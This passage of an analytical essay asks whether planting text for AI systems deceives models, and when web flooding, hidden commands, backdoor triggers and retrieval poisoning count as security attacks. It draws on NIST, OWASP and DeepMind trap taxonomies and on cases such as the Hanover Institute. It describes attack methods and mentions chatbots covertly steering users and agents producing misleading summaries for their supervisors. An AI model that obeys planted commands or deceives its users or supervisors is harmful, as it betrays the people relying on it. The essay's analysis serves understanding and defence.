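Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book Noggle also discusses, doubts that any strict definition will work. He thinks we call an influence manipulative when the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism seems to fit it. But a language model is a mechanism, so for a model the description would be literal. We also say that a pilot manipulates a plane's controls, without meaning that the pilot tricks the plane. "Manipulating a model" could therefore mean something like tricking it, as Iago tricks Othello, or something like operating it,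 as a pilot operates a plane.

### Three positions

On the literal view, publishers can manipulate and deceive models in the same sense that they can manipulate and deceive people. The main argument is that models have states that function as beliefs. After reading that Velnitsa has fallen, the relief organization's agent might cancel the truck, warn the dispatcher about the road and plan another delivery around the town. A reliable correction could lead it to reverse all three decisions. If a dog's decisions changed together like this in response to evidence, we would readily say that the dog believed something. By definition, deception requires nothing more of its target than belief.

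One objection is that these states are too unstable to be beliefs. A person who thinks a town has fallen still thinks so in the next conversation, but a model may treat the town as captured in one conversation and free in another, as Mistral Large did with Volnoye. A defender of the literal view can reply that a page read during a task affects only what the agent believes in that task, whereas text absorbed in training may affect what the model believes in general. This reply is reasonable, though it means that one model can have many sets of beliefs at once.

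On the shorthand view, "manipulating a model" means causing output its developer or user wouldn't want. Engineers say that a slightly altered image "fools" an object-recognition program without supposing that the program believes anything. This usage covers every technique and avoids disputes about machine minds, but it hides the practical difference between a system that works properly on misleading input and one that malfunctions. A smoke detector can give a false alarm because someone held a cigarette under it or because it has a short circuit, and it needs repair only in the second case.

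A person with a cigarette can use a smoke detector to deceive the people in a building, even if nobody can deceive the detector itself. On the conduit view, publishers likewise manipulate only people, such as the end reader or the developer, and do so through the model. The ATM example fits this view, since the customer lies to the bank's staff and not to the machine. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, also define AI manipulation by its effect on users, as an AI system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward a hidden objective.

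The model could also be a target even if the publisher only cares about what people end up believing or doing. Defenders of the conduit view often cite that aim to argue that only people are manipulated. In an example by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, which Noggle discusses, a man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him. The man wanted to get the psychiatrist to admit him, but he clearly manipulated the officer too. To show that a publisher manipulates only people, a defender of the conduit view would have to show that the model, unlike the officer, has no beliefs.

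### Six kinds of trap

Franklin and colleagues don't choose among these positions. They classify traps by the part of an agent's operation that each one targets:

- **Content injection traps** target perception, by putting commands where the agent's software will read them but a person looking at the page won't see them.
- **Semantic manipulation traps** target reasoning without giving commands, for example by repeating phrases such as "the industry-standard solution" until the agent's summary becomes more favorable.
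- **Cognitive state traps** target memory and learning, for example through false statements in documents that the agent looks up.
- **Behavioral control traps** target actions, using explicit commands such as one to send private data to the attacker.
- **Systemic traps** target many agents at once, for example with a fake financial report that makes them all sell the same stock.
- **Human-in-the-loop traps** turn the agent against the person supervising it, for example by making it produce misleading technical summaries that the person then approves.

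The last two examples come from The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. That article quotes Matija Franklin as saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the DeepMind paper calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop traps a more theoretical threat.

An engineer could use this classification without deciding whether agents have beliefs, but the paper's wording fits different views in different places. It explains some semantic manipulation by saying that models share human cognitive biases, which suggests the literal view. It also compares agents to self-driving cars that have to recognize tampered road signs, which fits the shorthand view equally well. Human-in-the-loop traps fit the conduit view best, since the person is the target. The researchers ask in their conclusion, which The Decoder quotes, what "our most powerful tools will be made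 to believe". This combines the literal and shorthand ways of speaking, since we don't usually think of tools as having beliefs.

### False evidence, a trigger and a command

False evidence is the easiest case for the literal view, because it can mislead even a perfect reasoner. Suppose such a reasoner starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that the town of Velnitsa has fallen. Suppose also that a report of the capture is four times as likely to appear if the town has fallen as if it hasn't. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. Three independent reports multiply the original odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, raising the probability to about 88%.

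Now suppose that one publisher wrote all three reports and disguised them as the work of separate newspapers. Together they may be worth little more than one report, so the reasoner should have stayed near 31%. The evidence was misleading, but the reasoner made no mistake in its reasoning, because nothing it could see connected the three reports.

If models have beliefs, this is deception in the ordinary sense. It is also trickery, but it doesn't bypass reason, because the publisher relies on the model drawing the conclusion that the evidence supports. Susser and colleagues similarly describe a deceived person as making a rational decision based on false beliefs. The shorthand view has more trouble here, because the model's output is false but follows correctly from its input, so the model, like the smoke detector above the cigarette, needs better information rather than repair.

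A meaningless trigger phrase is the opposite case. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in the training data, and a certain string of letters now makes the model produce gibberish. The string contains no claim that the model could believe or that evidence could contradict, and it isn't presented as a reason to do anything. It works because the attacker deliberately created a fault in the model.

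A defender of the literal view could compare planting the backdoor to what Noggle calls global manipulation, such as reprogramming a person's brain. But calling that manipulation assumes that the victim had a mind to interfere with, and whether a model has one is the point in dispute. The developer more clearly has a false belief, namely that the model is sound, and an attacker who conceals the backdoor wants the developer to keep believing it. This supports the conduit view, with the developer as the person deceived.

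A hidden command lies between these cases, and how to describe it depends on why the model obeys. Suppose a page contains concealed text telling AI systems to recommend a certain heater. The model can make the same recommendation for either of two reasons. It might mistake the command for one from the user or developer, much as a forged order deceives a soldier about who gave it. Or it might recognize that the command came from the page and follow it anyway, in which case the model would have no false belief about the source and the command would be more like a lever.

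When a model follows an injected command, researchers could try to determine whether it was deceived about the source by asking it, in a separate conversation, who wrote the command. A wrong answer would suggest deception, and a right answer would suggest that the model can identify the source but doesn't use that knowledge. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that can identify the source when asked may not do so during another task.

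Computer scientists call a program that another program tricks into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". Franklin and colleagues apply the term to agents that leak private data. It dates from 1988 and was never meant to imply that programs have beliefs, so it supports the shorthand view. Hidden commands, however, favor the conduit view, because the publisher hides them from the end reader and not from the model.

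### What makes a text convincing to models

How well the literal view fits also depends on whether models respond to the quality of evidence or only to its appearance. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) examined which web pages the models of the time sided with when real pages gave conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. A page's relevance to the question mattered much more than its style. Scientific references and a confident tone had little effect or made a page slightly less convincing. But models were substantially more likely to side with a page after a line was added at the top saying that the text was about the question, even though that line contained no evidence.

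Appearance seems to matter more in a newer test of research agents. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested misleading texts on six combinations of research software and language model. On average, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the source had high authority and 46.2% when it had low authority. Format made a larger difference. Texts that looked like research papers succeeded in 61.0% of cases, blog posts in 53.0%, news articles in 44.0% and social media posts in 37.5%.

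The newer study doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because it tested misleading pages, while Wan and colleagues compared existing ones. It is also reasonable to trust a paper more than a post when one can't check either. A publisher can exploit that trust because making a text look like a paper is much easier than doing the research.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examined what happens inside a model when it accepts a text. The study compared prompts that differed only in the authority of the wording, the credibility of the source, the evidence cited or the number of people who agreed. Each comparison yielded a pattern of internal activity. When the researchers artificially strengthened one of these patterns, the models followed the text more often, even in prompts that used one of the other cues. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" had almost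 no effect on the Qwen model.

Cited evidence and authoritative wording seem to work partly through the same mechanism. Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and the researchers seem to have found something like one. But a careful reasoner might also combine evidence, expertise and agreement into one judgment of credibility, so a shared mechanism isn't in itself a defect. The researchers tested this only on a simple task about colors.

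There is clearer evidence that models can recognize bad evidence and still rely on it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of figures such as customer retention. One source sometimes supported its estimate with an impossibly precise statistic. For example, an analyst claimed a retention rate of 49% with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, but a sample of 2,400 customers is too small for that precision.

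When the models saw a claim like this on its own and were told to check the statistics, all six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, however, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the analyst's figures were suspicious but still settled on an estimate of about 52–55%, although the other sources put the figure at around 82%. The models were much worse at spotting some less obvious flaws, so they may have relied on those statistics because they didn't see the problem.

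Pradhan and Goley also tried warning the models, and concluded that warnings caused general skepticism rather than better judgment. Their results seem somewhat better than that for some models. On their scale, 0 means the model follows the other sources and 1 means it follows the source with the statistics. A checklist naming the exact flaws lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible, and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. The model became too suspicious of valid statistics but better at distinguishing them from impossible ones, though a real user would seldom know which flaws to list.

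In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) more directly separated recognizing good evidence from using it. They gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had been right more often in the past. In separate requests, they asked each model which source was more reliable and which claim the model supported. They then swapped the sources' track records and measured how much each model's choices changed.

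| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choices after the swap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record, while Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified that source but ignored it. Track records had little effect on GPT-5.4's choices, but whether reports rested on independent evidence shifted them by 70.2 points. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question, 11 of the 13 models gave the right answer at least 96% of the time.

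These results give the literal view some support. Most of the models corrected themselves when they got decisive evidence, and some weighed uncertain evidence sensibly. The results don't prove that models have beliefs, and Zhang, Jiang and Lu explicitly don't assume that models reason as people do. The order of the reports, which has no bearing on who is right, shifted one older Qwen model's choices by 43.7 points. That model's errors look more like a fault than a response to bad reasons.

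Better reasoning doesn't protect a model from every kind of planted text. A model that gives proper weight to independent reports is less likely to be misled by obvious copies, but publishers then have more reason to disguise copies as independent reports. A publisher who does this deceives the model about where the reports came from, as in the example of the three newspapers.

### Who is wronged

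Even if someone can literally deceive a model, doing so may not wrong it. Noggle discusses three main explanations of why manipulation is wrong: it harms people, it undermines their autonomy, and it treats them as things. A model could be wronged in these ways only if it had interests, a life of its own to direct, or a claim to be treated as more than a thing. It could have beliefs that others can make false without having any of these. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue against Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so evidence of manipulation isn't enough to show that anyone lost autonomy.

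On the shorthand view, planting text resembles tampering with someone's instruments, and the model isn't a victim. A person who secretly miscalibrates a pharmacist's scale wrongs the pharmacist and the patients who get the wrong dose. Similarly, the heater company wrongs the parent who relies on the chatbot, and arguably the developer whose product it misused. This account of the harm is plausible, but it explains little about what is wrong when nobody gets hurt. Even if the parent's child never knocks the heater over, the company has still misled the parent about what to buy.

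The conduit view explains this better, because deceiving someone can be wrong even when it does no damage. Noggle describes an account by Massimo Renzo on which manipulators serve their own ends by using another person's ability to respond to reasons. The parent sensibly asks for advice and follows a recommendation, and the heater company depends on that. The same applies to investors who get a company's preferred account of its earnings from a chatbot, even if they lose no money.

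Telling people how a chatbot is trying to influence them can help them resist it. Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some participants saw notices identifying the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives, and their beliefs shifted 78% less toward its aim than those of participants who saw no notices. The result may not carry over to planted web pages. The chatbot in the experiment used emotionally manipulative tactics, but a chatbot that repeats a false report about Velnitsa may have no hidden aim and use no such tactics, so a useful notice would have to tell the reader who wrote the report.

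The canceled truck is harder to fit into a view that looks only for a deceived person. The publisher has harmed the residents of Velnitsa without manipulating them. The relief organization is in much the same position as the psychiatrist. Its staff may never have believed the report, but they allowed the agent to cancel deliveries without approval, so the publisher got the organization to do what he wanted. If the agent has beliefs, it is in the police officer's position. If it doesn't, the publisher has still used the organization's procedures against it, and both the organization and the residents have a complaint against him.

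## Whether it is a security attack

Suppose the relief organization reports the canceled truck to its security team, which has to decide whether anyone attacked the organization's systems. The publisher put a false report on his own website, and the organization's agent visited the site and read it. He never accessed the organization's systems himself.

Security specialists usually define an attack by the property it threatens: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Someone who secretly copies a hospital's patient records violates confidentiality, because an outsider can now read them. Someone who changes a patient's recorded blood type violates integrity, because the record is no longer what the hospital entered. Someone who locks the files and demands a ransom violates availability, because doctors can't open them when they need to.

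The US standards agency NIST defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorized access to a system's services, resources or information, or "an attempt to compromise system integrity, availability, or confidentiality". NIST's *attack* entry also has a broader definition, which covers any malicious activity that tries to collect, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy a system's resources or the information itself. Both definitions cover attempts, including failed ones.

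A hospital record keeps its integrity as long as nobody alters it without permission. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, defines integrity violations more broadly, by how the system behaves. The attacker interferes with the system to make it "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker. The Velnitsa publisher altered nothing that belonged to anyone else, so he violated the agent's integrity only in this broader sense, if at all.

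### How two standard references classify it

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. Three goals are to violate integrity, availability and privacy (the field's usual word for confidentiality). The fourth is misuse, which means getting around a developer's restrictions on what the system may produce.

The other common reference is OWASP's list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. OWASP is a nonprofit software security foundation. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in the 2025 edition, calls data poisoning an integrity attack and defines it as manipulating data to introduce "vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases". In one of its scenarios, a malicious actor or competitor creates falsified documents for a model to train on.

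| Method | Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted in training data | Backdoor poisoning, which can violate integrity or privacy | Data and model poisoning |
| False claims planted in training data | Data poisoning, which can violate integrity or availability | Data and model poisoning |
| False claims planted in documents that a system looks up | A technique of indirect prompt injection, which violates integrity | Data and model poisoning, if the system stores the documents as lists of numbers |
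| Injected instruction | Indirect prompt injection, which can violate integrity, availability or privacy | Prompt injection |
| False answer that nobody planted | Outside the taxonomy | Misinformation |

Vassilev and colleagues classify false claims in retrieved documents as prompt injection. Their example is PoisonedRAG, whose planted texts supported a false answer but contained no commands for the model. The grouping still makes sense because they also classify attacks by what the attacker has to control. Whether attackers plant false claims or instructions, they have to control a document the system reads while answering.

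The two references differ more on errors that nobody intended. Vassilev and colleagues leave out inaccuracy that arises without an adversary. OWASP lists risks whatever their cause, so something on its list isn't necessarily an attack. Its misinformation entry includes answers that a model made up. Even its prompt injection entry covers input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The canceled truck might also come under "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving an AI system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. That entry would apply even if the report about Velnitsa had been an honest mistake.

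A high rank also does not mean that many attacks have happened. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection came first in the 2026 edition, for the third year in a row, and data and model poisoning came fifth. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection would not have made the list if it were based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injection, so few successful cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if specialists overestimated the danger.

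### The argument from integrity

The case for calling web flooding an attack goes roughly like this:

1. An adversary who deliberately makes a system give wrong output violates its integrity, which is an attack.
2. Someone who floods the web to influence AI systems deliberately makes them give wrong output.
3. So flooding the web to influence AI systems is an attack.

The first premise is ambiguous, because "wrong" can mean false or contrary to what the developer intended. Suppose a government builds a chatbot to deny a massacre, and exiled journalists publish so many accounts of the massacre that the chatbot starts describing it. Its answers are now true, but it no longer does what the government intended, just as the journalists wanted. By Vassilev and colleagues' definition, the journalists have violated its integrity. So the premise matches the definition only if "wrong" means contrary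 to the developer's intentions. This also means that violating a system's integrity can be the right thing to do.

The second premise is too strong, because flooding often fails to change an AI system's answers. This is easy to fix, since trying to change them counts as an attack even if it fails. But the argument then depends on whether the publisher intended to change the answers. Chinese state media, for example, write mainly for people, so they may not be attacking models even if they influence them more than many deliberate campaigns do.

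A better version of the argument avoids both problems. Someone attacks a system's integrity if he tries to make it fail to meet its developer's objectives so that it produces output he wants. A publisher who floods the web with a claim he knows is false, hoping that chatbots will repeat it as fact, is therefore attacking every chatbot whose developer wants it to be accurate.

### Nobody breaks in

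The publisher might answer that he only put pages on his own website, which anyone may do, and that the developers sent crawlers to collect them.

However, under NIST's definition, an attempt to compromise integrity counts as an attack even without unauthorized access. Security specialists already accept that an attack can consist entirely of permitted acts. In a denial-of-service attack, for example, the attacker requests pages from a public website so often that it stops responding to anyone else. Everyone is allowed to request a page, and each request may look ordinary.

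Poisoning has never required a break-in either. The first known poisoning attack, which researchers developed in 2006, used misleading network traffic to confuse a program that was learning to recognize computer worms. Vassilev and colleagues also describe three real cases:

- In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay by talking to it, and the company took it down after less than a day.
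- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, so that their later malicious emails would get through.
- Someone submitted many similar samples of one kind of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that analyzes suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify that ransomware.

In each case, the attackers used a channel that was open to ordinary users, and the system learned from what they sent.

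Vassilev and colleagues seem to contradict this when they write that poisoning requires control over the training process and is therefore difficult in practice. But by control over training data they mean being able to insert or change some of the examples, which Tay's users could do by posting on Twitter. Their point about difficulty is still relevant to flooding because language models, unlike Tay, Gmail's filter and VirusTotal, generally don't keep learning from new material after their release. This makes them harder to poison, but trying to poison them is still an attack.

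The lack of a break-in may matter more in court, since some computer-misuse laws depend on unauthorized access.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Another objection is that a system can perform wrongly only if there is a standard for how it should perform. The developer of a program that adds numbers can say exactly which outputs are correct. Nobody has written down the correct answer to whether Ukraine should give up territory for peace, so it is unclear what standard a flood of articles on that question could violate.

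Developers specify how their systems should behave, though seldom by listing correct answers. They can use post-training and written instructions to set rules for how a system answers, for example that it should present the main positions on a disputed question and say who holds them. An answer can break such a rule even when no position is officially correct.

Suppose one office publishes a thousand articles under invented Ukrainian names, all in favor of giving up territory. If a chatbot then tells users that most Ukrainian commentators support this, it has misdescribed Ukrainian opinion, and we can say so without deciding whether Ukraine should give up territory. If the articles only lead the chatbot to mention an argument it would otherwise have left out, it may have done what its developer wanted.

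This reply works only for rules that the developer has set. Outsiders often can't check those rules, because many developers keep their instructions confidential. The rules may also be vague or unfair. When a question is contested, anyone who calls a campaign an attack should therefore say which rule it was trying to make the system break.

### Advertising, lobbying and social engineering

A hotel that rewrites its website for chatbots wants output that serves its own interests, as does a lobby group that publishes reports in the hope that politicians' AI assistants will quote them. If wanting such output were enough to make someone an attacker, both would be attackers. Some security writing comes close to this view. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* presents all six of Franklin and colleagues' traps as attacks, including those that rely only on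 carefully chosen wording. By that standard, repeatedly calling a hotel "the ideal choice for families" on its website might count as an attack on chatbots that read it.

The definition from Vassilev and colleagues avoids this result because it also requires the system to misperform. A chatbot that quotes the hotel's correct prices is working as intended, and so is one that cites the lobby group's accurate report and names the publisher.

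Motive is a poor test for excluding ordinary advertising, although CISA's *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines an attacker as a party acting with "malicious intent to compromise an information system". The company that hid instructions about its heater only wanted to sell heaters, and may have meant no harm. OWASP's scenario about falsified training documents also includes competitors, whose motives are presumably commercial. Those documents are a problem because they are false, whatever the reason for writing them.

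Under this account, some advertising counts as an attack, such as the invented expert tests of the Apollo-9 fitness tracker. That seems acceptable, because people already call some advertising fraud without condemning the rest.

Security specialists have drawn a similar line for attacks on people. Social engineering means getting people to do something by deceiving them rather than by breaking software. For example, a thief posing as a company's director emails the accountant to ask for an urgent payment. Security teams treat the email as an attack, even though anyone may write to that address and the accountant does what she would normally do when the director asks. A salesman who persuades the same accountant to buy software has also used words to get her to spend the company's money, but nobody calls him an attacker if he was honest about who he was and what he was selling.

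People who work on AI security already describe AI systems in similar terms. In the announcement of OWASP's 2026 list (OWASP, 2026), its founder, Steve Wilson, says security should assume AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled".

The precedent is a stronger reason to call injected instructions attacks than to call false claims attacks. Someone who phones the relief organization's dispatcher, poses as one of its drivers and says the road to Velnitsa is closed is using social engineering. If he instead gets a false story into a newspaper the dispatcher happens to read, most people would call it disinformation, although the truck stays in the depot either way. The caller relies on a colleague's authority, much as an injected instruction relies on the user's. The Velnitsa page is more like the newspaper story, but it is closer to the phone call if the publisher wrote it to make delivery agents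 cancel trips, because he would then be trying to trigger an action inside the organization rather than persuade readers.

### Four cases

How easy it is to call something an attack depends largely on what we need to know to see that the system has misperformed.

A backdoor is the clearest case of a security attack. No developer wants a model that produces gibberish whenever it sees a certain string of letters, so nobody has to check facts about the world to see that something is wrong. Backdoors are much harder to detect than to classify. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors can't be distinguished from patterns that occur naturally in the data. For example, a model might learn from ordinary text to switch to German whenever a certain Bavarian village comes up. That behavior would be a backdoor only if an attacker had planted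 it.

An injected instruction is nearly as clear a case, because the question is who has the authority to give the chatbot orders. Even if the company's heater were the safest one on sale, hidden text telling a chatbot to recommend it would still be an attempt to take over a choice that belongs to the user and the developer. An injected instruction can also threaten availability, for example by telling a chatbot that it isn't allowed to search the web, and confidentiality, by telling it to forward private emails.

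The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found are harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, from indirect ones, in which a third party plants text in something the system reads. A button that fills in a request to remember the company behind it as a trusted source fits neither description well, because the request is sent as if the user wrote it, but the user is the victim. Whether it is an attack depends on whether the user knew what the request contained, so a company that displayed the full text next to the button would have a good defense.

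A claim on a retrieved page is an attack only if it is false and the publisher knows it. A reporter who confused Velnitsa with a neighboring village might publish the same sentence as the propagandist and lead a chatbot to the same wrong answer, but the reporter would only have made a mistake. The page alone may not show whether the error was deliberate, so identifying an attack can require finding out who controls the town and what the publisher knew. Both questions have answers, although what the publisher knew may never become public.

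PoisonedRAG's place in the taxonomy doesn't settle this case, because its texts were put straight into a fixed collection, whereas a false page on the web reaches the system in the same way as a true one. A false report also may not exploit the machine at all. Vassilev and colleagues define their subject as attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. A trigger phrase does this, but a false report could mislead a careful person just as easily, which puts the case at the edge of their taxonomy. It can still be an attack under NIST's general definition, which doesn't depend on the method.

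A mass of one-sided opinion has the weakest claim to being a security attack. An example would be 100,000 essays, all signed by their real authors, arguing that Ukraine should give up territory. OWASP's definition of poisoning includes manipulating data to introduce biases, but applying it to these essays requires a standard to measure bias against, and nobody has specified what share of the essays in a training set should take each side. If the campaign raised the share of essays on the web that favor giving up territory from 60% to 90%, neither figure would be the correct one. Anyone who says the campaign has biased a model needs a view of what a fair answer would be, and people who disagree about the war will probably disagree about that too.

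It is much easier to judge whether the campaign is an attack if one office wrote all the essays and signed them with invented names. Those names are false regardless of anyone's view of the war. If the developer wants the chatbot to describe accurately who holds which opinion, the campaign is an attack for the same reason that a fabricated fact is.

### An attack on the system and propaganda for its users

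A disinformation campaign aimed at AI systems can be both a security attack and propaganda. Similarly, someone who breaks into a television station to broadcast a political speech attacks the station and directs propaganda at its viewers. Vassilev and colleagues write that attackers could turn chatbots against their users, for example to spread targeted misleading information, and that integrity violations exploit the trust users place in these systems.

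The attack and the propaganda can succeed or fail separately. If a journalist reads in a chatbot's answer that Velnitsa has fallen, then phones someone in the town and learns that it hasn't, the publisher has made the chatbot give a false answer without convincing its user. If every chatbot rejects his page but a few people find it through a link and believe it, the propaganda has worked and the attack has failed. When the delivery agent cancels the truck, the attack succeeds without persuading anyone.

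The content and sources of the Pravda network's articles are enough to show that many of them are propaganda. Calling the network an attack on AI systems also requires evidence that its operator wanted those systems to repeat the articles. That intent is probable but not proven.

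## Openly declared, truthful and defensive texts written for machines

The Pravda network has millions of pages that look like the work of independent news sites, and many of them are false. Other publishers also write for AI systems but tell the truth, say who they are or publish very little. Comparing them with the network helps show what is objectionable about writing for AI systems.

### The Hanover Institute

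In August 2026 a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports on Israel, the Palestinians and antisemitism. Porath (2026), in *Israel’s flailing chatbot army*, counted 124 papers and more than 560,000 words between 6 and 14 August, with 73 of the papers published on two days. None of the 124 papers named a researcher. Nearly every headline was a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?"

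Piro, a New York media company, runs the site. The company works for the German branch of the advertising group Havas, which has a contract with LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. Piro has registered in the United States as a foreign agent, so its agreements are public. The first, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), is a $900,000 work order for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot". It sets aside $400,000 for video production and doesn't mention chatbots. In July a second order added $100,000 for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry. The Jerusalem Post points out that the filings don't show that either sum went only to Hanover, so the site's cost is unknown.

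The evidence that Piro had AI systems in mind is stronger than any public evidence about the Pravda network's operator. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the site has an llms.txt file, which gives language models a simplified version of a site's contents. Some publishing tools create this file automatically, so it is weak evidence by itself. But according to Porath, Piro built the site with res.ai, a service that analyzes how chatbots find their sources. Piro also sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", whose sales page lists two audiences, "the engine that recommends you, and the person who believes it". Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg, however, told Politico, which first reported on the site, that the aim of the Israeli work was to put accurate, sourced facts into the public record.

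AI probably wrote most of the text as well. 404 Media ran three articles through a detection program, which attributed everything except the bibliographies to AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) tested 12 articles with another program, which flagged 11 with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Such programs make mistakes, but few human teams could write more than 30 long reports a day.

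Much of the content seems accurate. One report, by the Hanover Institute (2026), rebuts a conspiracy theory about the Rothschild banking family. It says ChatGPT refuted the theory every time when asked about it in 20 different ways, while 56% of the relevant posts in a Reddit search affirmed it. Another report contradicts Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, by calling foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents.

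Even so, Porath finds that the framing consistently casts doubt on criticism of Israel. An article on food supplies to Gaza argues that a seventh organization reaching the same conclusion as the others wouldn't change the kind of evidence available. But a conclusion is stronger when separate investigations reach it. The article's argument would hold if the organizations had all relied on the same evidence, like the three newspaper reports that one publisher wrote.

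A report can also misstate its own sources. Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) sensibly warns that results from deliberately provoked chatbots don't describe ordinary use. It cites an audit in which 94.9% of the toxic responses that mentioned the Holocaust misrepresented it, "including denial and blaming Jews for it". But the report's conclusion describes this finding as "the Holocaust denial that 94.9% of those Holocaust-touching responses reproduced". A chatbot that retrieved only the conclusion would get the wrong version.

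Politico found that ChatGPT cited the site in answers to neutral questions. When The Jerusalem Post asked whether the Israeli army is the most moral in the world, Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, Claude and Gemini didn't cite it, and Grok used no sources. That question nearly matches the title of a Hanover report, which makes a citation much more likely. Nobody has measured how often ordinary users see the site's claims.

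### A notice at the foot of the page

Each Hanover report ends with a notice that Piro distributes it for Havas on behalf of LaPam. According to the site, it is government-funded and therefore doesn't call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". Porath reports that the site originally claimed to have no outside funding. The copies Piro filed on 7 August already include the notice, so the site either removed that claim very early or carried it along with the notice.

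Hanover says it files every report with the U.S. Department of Justice. By 4 September, Piro's filings of such material in the department's register had reached number 60. That is fewer than half of the 124 papers Porath had counted three weeks earlier, though some filings may contain several reports.

Someone who gets a report's findings from a chatbot may not learn who paid for the report, even though a person who opens it can find out. Software that prepares web pages for training is usually designed to discard footers, because they repeat on every page of a site. A search tool may keep the footer but give the model only the passages that match the question. In the report on racial bias, the notice comes after the conclusion, six frequently asked questions, the list of sources and the site's menu. A model that receives the notice may still leave it out of the answer. Another website may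 also repeat a Hanover figure without the notice, and a chatbot that relies on that website won't receive it.

The best available test concerns similar websites run by Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a $46.5 million contract with Israel, under which Parscale promised "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". His sites name the State of Israel in a notice at the bottom. The news site Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from one of these sites, Paxpoint.org. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the site's connection to Israel, while Perplexity and Copilot did not.

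This was an easy test because the question named the site, which gave the chatbots a reason to describe it. Most users will ask about a subject rather than a site. When Drop Site asked Perplexity whether more military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, the chatbot answered "Yes", and the first source it listed was another of Parscale's sites. A reader would have had to open that page and scroll to the bottom to learn who was behind it.

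The sites don't always have such an effect. In April, Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reported that a ChatGPT search using wording from one site cited none of them. Parscale's team says AI systems are incorporating its material but has declined to publish data.

Piro could have made its notice much more likely to reach the end reader. The report on racial bias names the sponsor once but states seven times that a model declined 56% of ordinary prompts about Jewish people, so a search tool would find that figure in several sections. If each section began with a phrase such as "the Hanover Institute, which Israel's government funds", a tool that retrieved the claim would usually retrieve the sponsor's name too. Piro sells its knowledge of what chatbots pick up, so it presumably knows this.

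Hanover defends its anonymous authorship by arguing that readers should judge a finding by its sources and not by who assembled them. This works for a single statistic, which a reader can look up, but not for the selection of sources, because checking every source in a report won't reveal the ones the writer left out. Readers who know that a government paid for the report have a reason to look for those omissions.

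The site's name makes the problem worse. Alice Lee of NewsGuard told Responsible Statecraft that Hanover is a "perfect mimicry" of a credible American think tank. Even when a chatbot correctly attributes a claim to the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy," the reader will probably picture independent researchers. The notice corrects that impression for people who visit the site, but Piro designed the site with chatbots in mind.

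### Writers and fact-checkers

Some people openly write for AI systems under their own names. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen advised other writers to treat AI systems as part of their audience. His reasons include the chance to teach these systems things or change their views, and the hope of being remembered. *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his idea that AI systems given enough of a person's text might extract "a model of how you think", which future readers could talk to. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* adds that he wants more influence over the world.

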